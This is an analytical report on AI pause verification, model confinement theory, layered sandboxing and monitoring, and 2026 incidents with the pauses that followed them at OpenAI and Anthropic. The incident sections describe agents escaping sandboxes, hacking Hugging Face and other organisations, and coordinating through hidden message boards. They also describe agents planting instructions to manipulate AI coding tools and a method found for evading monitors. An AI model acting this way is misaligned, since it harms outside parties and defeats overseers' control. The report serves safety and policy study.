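Restrictions on algorithmic research would be hard to verify because much of this research needs little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers found around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster that the 2025 draft would require anyone to declare. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

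Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale. The people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to keep track of many of them, and most would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

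He lists 28 possible mechanisms and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be most effective against secret projects. A US financial regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and a treaty could also offer informants and their families asylum. At known AI companies, software could scan code for banned research and alert a human only when it found something. Inspectors could also check every training run on declared chips for unfamiliar methods. These checks would stop a secret project from using the world's largest data centres to exploit a discovery, though they would not catch the discovery itself.

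Automating AI research could undermine many of these measures. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts, so fewer people could be interviewed or inform on it. The halt would depend even more on finding small hidden data centres, which is the task inspectors are worst at.

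There is also disagreement over whether to keep algorithmic research secret. When Plan A was released, a critic argued in the discussion that limits on data centres would fail if researchers could still publish a far more efficient algorithm, and wanted to restrict such knowledge to people with security clearance. The plan's writers replied that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, but that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing.

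### Objections and the drafters' replies

The obvious objection is that a country that complied would be exposed to a rival that cheated. Plan A calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan aims to finish sooner. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total, which counts against relying on such percentages. The estimate of a decade also depends on how quickly algorithms improve in secret, which is the hardest thing to check. The 2025 draft accepts that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

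Others fear that such an agreement would concentrate power. Governments would track researchers and control most of the world's advanced chips, and Scher himself warns that they could use the same tools for political repression. The drafters answer that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. It does little to reassure countries outside the council, which could attend review conferences and recommend changes but not vote on them. Plan A offers them a status that Astral Codex Ten describes as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", plus a share of the wealth.

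A halt would also delay benefits such as new medicines. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback and try to reduce it by keeping existing models and specialised AI legal. Kokotajlo's group denies that its plan would feel slow. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year under the slowdown, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Those numbers come from a scenario and are reassuring only to someone who already expects AI to be that powerful. Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, dismissed the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

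### The US–China talks of late 2026

Both plans depend on Washington and Beijing. The two governments agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues note, but their announced topics for the 2026 AI talks did not include a halt. At a summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The Chinese foreign ministry wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both draft plans instead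 leave the main decisions to two countries.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He was previewing a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for Shenzhen later that month, and he did not list limits on training among the topics. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

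The incident channel matches an early step in the 2025 draft, which recommended AI hotlines between the two governments as preparation for a treaty. Even this step is unfinished. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

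## Isolating a model: theory, tests and the incidents of 2026

No treaty is in force, so a developer worried about a model it has already built has to rely largely on isolating it. Computer scientists have worked on isolation since the 1970s and realised early that complete isolation would be hard.

### From confined programs to an AI in a box

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer wants the results but doesn't want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A leak is harder to detect than a wrong answer because it generally leaves no evidence.

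The program can leak data by writing to storage that another program reads later, or by hiding information in something it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. It can also use a covert channel, a side effect not meant for communication, such as the load the program puts on the computer. A covert channel may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would get a message through as long as the effect was not zero.

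Forbidding a confined program to call on any other program would prevent all of this. Lampson considered that rule impractical because it would have to cover even routine requests to the operating system, which can also leak information. His more workable version lets a confined program call on another program only if the customer trusts that program or it is confined as well. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and its designers have to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking them could also take a lot of resources, so he suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit the amount instead.

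*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines a similar arrangement for a powerful AI, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, and finds that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Unlike Lampson's program, an oracle has a human reader at the end of its one permitted channel. If that person acts on a wrong or manipulative answer, the answer affects the world outside the box.

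In both cases, each channel that makes the system useful is also a possible way out. A model that nobody can communicate with is safe but useless. A model that writes software needs somewhere to run its code and usually a supply of existing software to build on, so it needs more channels than an oracle. Developers in 2026 mostly wanted models that could do this kind of work.

### What the undecidability proof shows

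*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argued that perfect containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. It was published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021, and people sometimes take it to mean that isolation is hopeless. The proof is short enough for readers to check whether it supports that conclusion.

Alfonseca and colleagues treat containment as a decision. A machine runs a program R on an input D, which represents the state of the world. A control strategy must stop the machine if running R on D would harm humans and let it run otherwise. This requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and gives the right answer. They compare this procedure with the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed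 in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm gets to the harmful step only if T stops. It therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I.
4. Harm could then tell whether any program halts on any input. No procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

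Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate every possible program, and conclude that no procedure can contain it. A related result, Rice's theorem, implies that no general procedure can even determine whether a program is superintelligent.

The proof rules out a single test that works for every program, but it doesn't show that any particular system is impossible to isolate. Many programs are easy to judge, and a cautious test can block everything it can't clear. Such a test would stop some harmless programs, which violates the proof's definition of containment, but a developer might accept that. The proof itself relies on isolation at step 3, where T can do no harm while running because it has no contact with the outside world.

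Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argued that engineers can formally verify restricted kinds of software, such as train-scheduling programs, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would be far too complex to verify this way. This is a good argument against proving that the machine will behave well, but a weaker one against isolation, because verifying a barrier requires analysing only the barrier and its connections, which can be much simpler than the model behind it.

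They also concede that people run billions of programs every day with no proof of safety, and that computability theory cannot settle whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. For temporary containment, the theorem probably matters most when someone has to decide whether to lift the restriction. If release required a general test that could certify any model as harmless, some harmless models would never be released. Whoever makes the decision will have to rely on evidence about the particular model.

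### Barriers in layers and what they cost

Developers use several barriers because any one may fail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the attack on Hugging Face, gives a fairly detailed example.

The innermost layer is workload isolation. OpenAI now requires a stronger sandbox than before for untrusted code, including code written by a model, and for software that a model's output could compromise. Network isolation then separates the riskier workloads from the internet. OpenAI designed this layer so that losing control of one workload or supporting service would not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It also removed some shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permanent access rights that an intruder could take over.

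Monitoring is supposed to catch whatever gets through. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

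This is a sensible default, because uncertainty leads to a pause and nobody has to prove an attack is under way. Up to an hour could still pass between the first sign of trouble and the halt. In the July attack, agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and had spread across several of its clusters by the next day, so a halt within an hour would have prevented much of the damage. But the hour starts only when the monitoring system flags something. Before the attack, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools.

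OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though this varies considerably between workloads. The stronger sandboxes also brought "great cost and delays" to research, which OpenAI didn't quantify. These safeguards take up resources every day, even when nothing goes wrong, so competing developers will be constantly tempted to relax them.

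### The failures of 2026

The most serious known failure was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces to training runs in May. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disclosed a different kind of failure in its own tests in August. The table also includes the September lapse that led to OpenAI's 11-day halt, which The Straits Times attributed to a configuration error.

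| Who ran the models | Date | Class of fault | Outside party affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in training | May to early July | Software flaws in a shared internal service | None named | Staff saw part of it in late May; an outage on 4 July led to a security response |
| OpenAI, in cybersecurity tests | 8 to 19 July | Software flaws at OpenAI and at outside companies | Hugging Face; a customer of Modal, a cloud company | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; an alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July |
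| AISI, testing Anthropic and OpenAI models | 25 to 28 July | Internet access on and safety filters off, both by design | Real people and organisations | AISI's own investigation |
| OpenAI, research model | September | Misconfiguration | None named | OpenAI's disclosure |

OpenAI's sandboxes in the first two cases had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared, internet-connected internal service that supplied software packages. Lampson's rule would have forbidden this access unless the service could be trusted to withstand misuse by the agents, and it couldn't. Agents also used the service's storage to leave messages for each other. OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone, but the messages let agents in separate sandboxes share discoveries and divide up the work.

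After the outage in early July, OpenAI closed a route it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July, when the rebuild was complete, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. The security team had fixed the known faults without understanding that the agents were looking for others.

OpenAI also had the information before it acted on it. One internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not recognise their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI connected its own agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after an agent had first reached the internet. METR and Redwood Research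 investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The account of what went wrong in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

The choice of task also contributed. The agents were working on very difficult hacking exercises and rarely gave up. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to stop, might have reduced their attempts to break out of the sandboxes and taken much less work than adding another layer of security.

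The AISI case is different because the agents never left the institute's sandboxes, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explained. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so only the limits of the assignment separated them from real targets. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. Some also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

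AISI believes the attempts failed and caused no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. The case is still valuable because, unlike most incident reports, it includes a rate. About 8% of the runs went outside their scope when nothing physically prevented it. This figure comes from difficult hacking exercises with safety filters off, and the rate might be much lower for ordinary work.

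AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, although the activity had gone on over four days in July. OpenAI had the same problem on a larger scale, taking far longer to notice the breach than to stop it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester had disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI, and that some of the attempts on outside systems had succeeded. The Straits Times reported that, by late October, OpenAI's review of its models' past activity had led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents.

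### How much a stress test can prove

The agents that tested OpenAI's research environments during the September halt found flaws that nobody at the company had known about, and OpenAI fixed them before training resumed. Even a carefully built sandbox can inherit flaws from other people's software. One of those the agents found was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version.

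An exercise like this reveals particular flaws that the developer can then fix, but it cannot prove that none remain. A team that finds nothing may have run out of time or skill, or lacked access to the weak part of the system.

A second, independent team helps show how many flaws remain undiscovered. If it mostly finds flaws the first team already listed, few probably remain, whereas little overlap suggests many more. METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 found several new vulnerabilities, which suggests that OpenAI's own list was far from complete at the time.

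Test results also go out of date, because any later change to the settings can introduce a fault. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research environments before September, and a configuration error still gave a model internet access. The model inside the sandbox may also be more capable than the agents that tested it, particularly if the training run is meant to make the model stronger. Both are good reasons to test continuously, as OpenAI now says it is doing, and to repeat the tests before putting a more capable model in the same sandbox.

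### Quarantine after a system has spread

In July, OpenAI could stop the evaluation runs behind the attack because they were on its own computers. No single company could switch off a system that had copied itself onto machines around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, assesses what the United States, acting alone and at short notice, could do about such a system. It assumes that the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat and considers three options with potentially global reach.

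The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The effect on the AI is uncertain, since a windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold and large data centres may be well shielded. The power grid is more exposed, so people would lose electricity and communications they might need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate. Much of the damage would be permanent, so this option could hardly count as temporary containment.

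Shutting down the internet would be easier to reverse. Governments could try to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, or the physical connections. Vermeer thinks the naming system might be the easiest to disrupt, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The physical network has more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic but not stop all of it.

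Shutting down the internet would cause enormous collateral damage, because financial systems, industrial controls, public safety and military functions all depend on it. It would only slow the AI's spread. People would still have to find and delete the existing copies while coordinating without the internet, and it is unclear how they could tell when it was safe to reconnect.

The third option is to release other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. They would do less damage to infrastructure than a pulse or a shutdown, but they could escape control themselves, and restrictions tight enough to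 prevent this might make them too weak to defeat the rogue AI. A switch for turning the vermin off afterwards would be ideal, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the rogue AI might exploit it, and without a switch the vermin could keep running after the emergency.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that prevention matters most. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better wherever authorities can identify specific targets. Countries that had planned together could take many such measures at once.

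Any response would also depend on working out what had happened. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and correct attribution emerged as a key need. Attribution could be slow. Even with access to its own systems' records, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure to realise that the attackers were its own agents.

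## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Once OpenAI realised in July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, it began to shut down parts of its research. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic between them halted tool use, reinforcement learning, pretraining and a product launch. No law required these pauses, and nearly everything the public knows about them comes from the two companies.

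### OpenAI's summer pauses

The summer halt consisted of several overlapping pauses. Right after the attack, OpenAI paused inference (running a model rather than training it) in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited form of code execution "fairly quickly" and then decided job by job what else could resume, so this restriction had no single end date.

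The next pause came after a test result led OpenAI to conclude, on the night of 6 August, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The next day, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. These included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and better protection for the model's parameters.

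This pause had one of the clearest exit conditions of the year, because each job could restart once it ran under the new controls. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation met them, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment jobs to the new controls first. Engineers can check whether a job has the right sandbox far more easily than whether a model is safe, but passing that check shows only that the sandbox is set up correctly. OpenAI also both wrote the controls and judged whether each job met them.

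During its two-week pause in RL training, OpenAI attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It announced the pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, so outsiders could not have held it to a condition for restarting. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI did not say how much computing power the pause had freed or left idle.

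The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI first wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, but did not say how much would be enough. It lifted the hold on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

About three weeks later, a research model found a way out of its restricted environment. Securing those environments was one of the main purposes of the summer pauses, and OpenAI had evidently only partly secured them. The incident doesn't prove that OpenAI had restarted too early, since a misconfiguration can appear at any time.

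### The September halt

News reports disagree about when OpenAI's training halt began. Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gives 2 September. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. The earlier date is probably a slip, because OpenAI counted 11 days from the start of the halt to the restart on 1 October, which matches 20 September.

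Accounts of the trigger differ too. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. That timing makes the halt look like a response to bad publicity. OpenAI instead attributed it to the escape on 20 September, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The 11-day count supports OpenAI's version, but it also comes from OpenAI. The company may have stopped some work that day and announced a wider halt later.

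The halt covered RL training, evaluation and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models, and was broader than the RL pause in the summer. The main exception was the security testing, for which OpenAI used the models that were best at hacking. This was a sensible use of the time, but it meant the models most able to break out were in use during a halt intended to contain them.

OpenAI said at the time that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to "hit pause" again in future. The test results give a better idea of how much confidence it required. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the research environments were still connected to a few outside services for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found vulnerabilities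 in almost all of them. But OpenAI said, in a passage The Tribune quoted, that the agents had no way to get online that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing.

OpenAI restarted training while escape was still possible, after fixing the flaws it knew about and with some evidence that its monitors would notice an easy escape. That standard seems reasonable, since no test can rule out every flaw, but it relies heavily on the monitors.

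The only outside evidence on the monitors came from METR and Redwood Research, which had found a way for agents to evade monitoring but had not verified OpenAI's fixes. They published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times, three weeks after training had resumed. Because their work was a pilot review from earlier in the year, it can't substitute for an inspection of the defences OpenAI relied on to restart training.

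OpenAI wrote in November that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee those decisions. This wording leaves open whether either body had a say in September.

The public learned of the restart from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. By then OpenAI had been training again for 22 days, twice as long as the halt had lasted. The late disclosure did no obvious harm, because no rival had promised to stay paused while OpenAI was paused. In a coordinated pause, the same delay could have left the other companies waiting for three weeks while one of them trained.

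OpenAI kept one restriction after the halt. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and gives them an "offline world" of stored web pages to practise on. It intends to do this until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but did not say what those safeguards would look like, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The lack of a clear condition for lifting the restriction is less worrying than it would be for a halt. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet, so it can keep the restriction for a long time without stopping its research and has less reason to lift it early.

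### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still halted, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance what the new model could do against its unauthorised behaviour.

It is unclear whether this was a pause or a cancellation. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of "holding back" models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which implies it could still release the model. But models go out of date within months, so OpenAI might prefer to work on a successor and never release Astra, even without deciding to cancel it.

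### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Staff had discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. That summer, Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier RL environments (the settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

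Suspending the RL environments may have been more useful than stopping evaluations. Stopping an evaluation removes one opportunity to misbehave, but fixing the training can change how the model behaves everywhere, since a broken environment can reward a model for cheating. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported Amodei's admission that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less serious, and that they happened partly because it had failed to filter out all its broken training environments.

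In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risk could keep up. Infobae pointed out that Anthropic had committed itself only to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. The steps that would slow development depended on rivals and governments.

The announcement of 30 November partly answered this criticism. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without an incident prompting the delay. Amodei explained in his essay that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

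Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company was also setting up computing systems that would make the model's parameters harder to steal.

Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, another Associated Press story. This is better than a fixed date alone, because training can't resume until the work is good enough, but Amodei gave no measure of what would satisfy him. The security half of the condition is easier to judge, since engineers can see whether the new systems are running. Alignment research has no such clear finishing point, and six weeks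 is a short time for it.

Unlike OpenAI's halts, the delay takes effect before the model exists. A company that stops at this stage has no new system to guard and has not yet spent money on the computing power, so stopping should cost less than it would halfway through a run. But the company also has no new model to study, so its researchers have to prepare for the next generation by testing the current one.

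Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story published by Scripps News. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially. But CNN also reported that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most powerful lines. The value of the release pause depends on how Anthropic distinguishes an update from a new model.

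Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research is much shorter, but it would apply to each such model. On 3 December, Rojas was still reporting a January start for pretraining. Since pretraining can take months, the wait probably won't affect the delayed model until well into 2027, and Anthropic could drop the experiment before then.

### How much the pauses slowed AI development

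The pauses were not industry-wide. Anthropic kept releasing models while OpenAI was stopping and starting training, and OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October, before Anthropic postponed its own pretraining. Each company's pause therefore gave the other some time to catch up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI that autumn by about as much as Anthropic was planning to slow itself, which would have meant that Anthropic's delay lost it less ground to OpenAI.

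Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. By those estimates, six weeks could use up much of Anthropic's lead over an American rival but only about an eighth to a quarter of its lead over China. Domestic competition would therefore limit a longer pause first, and the US government could restrain that competition without China's agreement. Amodei nevertheless cites the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first as a main reason not to stop. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

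The delay looks smaller when compared with the speed of development. METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff to estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that speed, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and still make about as much progress in a year as in 92 weeks at the old speed. The actual delay was less than a complete stop, because it applied to only one stage of training and Anthropic's current models stayed available.

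The pauses probably did more to free up staff and time for repairs than to slow progress, which can still be worthwhile. Eleven days were enough for OpenAI to find and fix real flaws in its research environments, but either company would be much less likely to solve a hard research problem in a pause of this length.

### Restraint or commercial convenience

In 2023, no company heeded the call to stop training. In 2026, OpenAI showed that a leading developer can halt its most advanced training, fix a problem and resume within two weeks. Anthropic then paused training for several weeks, although no incident had forced it to. Lotz reported that both companies acknowledged that slowing down hurt them competitively.

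Critics had already suggested self-interested motives in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation, argued that a slowdown could delay strict legislation such as Sanders's ban and let the leading companies concentrate on earning back what they had spent. It also argued that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up, and that safety would be a convenient public reason for a slowdown if the leading companies' models had stopped improving.

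These explanations fit the general call for a slowdown better than the pauses themselves. Costly standards and export limits hold competitors back, but a company that halts only its own training lets them catch up. METR's estimate also counts against the idea that Anthropic was hiding a plateau. The point about legislation is harder to dismiss, because a voluntary pause can make a compulsory one seem unnecessary. Amodei did call for mandatory rules in his November essay, but a company may support a law it helped design.

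Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the call came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. He was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but this did not settle his main question, which was whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Eleven days later, on the day it announced the pretraining delay, its shares rose 15.9%. This makes it harder to argue that a company's share price would immediately fall if it paused. It doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because share prices move for many reasons and Anthropic's had fallen a long way since the first day of trading.

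In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, which would make the "delay" a normal gap between runs. Others replied that moving so many researchers was a sacrifice, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. The transfer of staff is the better argument, since a company that only wanted good publicity could easily have avoided it.

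On balance, the evidence suggests that the pauses were real and had safety purposes, though commercial interest may explain why they were short and generally left existing products on sale. Neither company has yet had to choose between ending a pause and letting a competitor pull far ahead, which would be a much better test of its motives. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would recognise this in time and then stop.

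### What outsiders could not check

Measuring a delay requires knowing what would have happened without it. Only the companies themselves know whether Anthropic was ready to start pretraining in November and how long OpenAI's RL runs would have taken without the summer pause. Watching the data centres from outside would not answer either question, because the chips can serve customers or run other experiments while one kind of training is halted.

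The public record is probably also selective. A company has good reasons to announce a pause it completed and few to announce one it abandoned early because a rival had released a better model. The pauses of 2026 therefore can't show how often companies abandon pauses.

Evaluators inside the companies could fill some of these gaps. Amodei's September plan would give them desks, access badges, company computers and direct contact with employees. With that access, they could compare the training schedule with the record of jobs that ran. The plan would also let them publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

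By December both companies had let evaluators in, but thezvi reported that neither was giving them the full access it had promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can already learn much about how fast a company is progressing. Confirming a pause would require more detailed records, which might reveal the research the company most wants to keep secret.

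### The main pauses compared

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Stated exit condition | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tool use in research clusters | Hugging Face attack | Frontier inference with code execution or tools that could reach the internet | Limited code execution, restored early | Each job judged safe to resume | From July; lifted job by job |
| OpenAI, work on Astra | Possible Critical cyber capabilities | Internal work that did not meet new security controls | Work that met them | Job meets the controls | From 7 August; lifted job by job |
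| OpenAI, RL training | Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | RL on the latest models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | None announced in advance | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | Same | The planned run | Smaller runs and evaluations | More evidence of alignment; amount not given | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September halt | Model's escape on 20 September | RL training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Security testing with those models | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days |
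| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | Release | Safety work on the company's models | OpenAI's safety standards | From 28 September; still held in November |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Decision to raise standards; no incident | Pretraining of the next model | Current models; safety and security work | Amodei satisfied with progress on safety | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
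| Anthropic, trial wait | Training ends on a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in capability research | Safety and security research | 14 days pass | 14 days per model |

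## Staged release and temporary withdrawal of models

Staged release restricts access to a finished model, whereas the pauses of 2026 mostly delayed models still in training. OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with a model whose main ability was writing plausible paragraphs.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI at first simply withheld the full model, then switched to what it called a "staged release" in May. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and one with 1.5 billion in November. Some researchers thought the caution was sensible, and others dismissed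 it as a publicity stunt.

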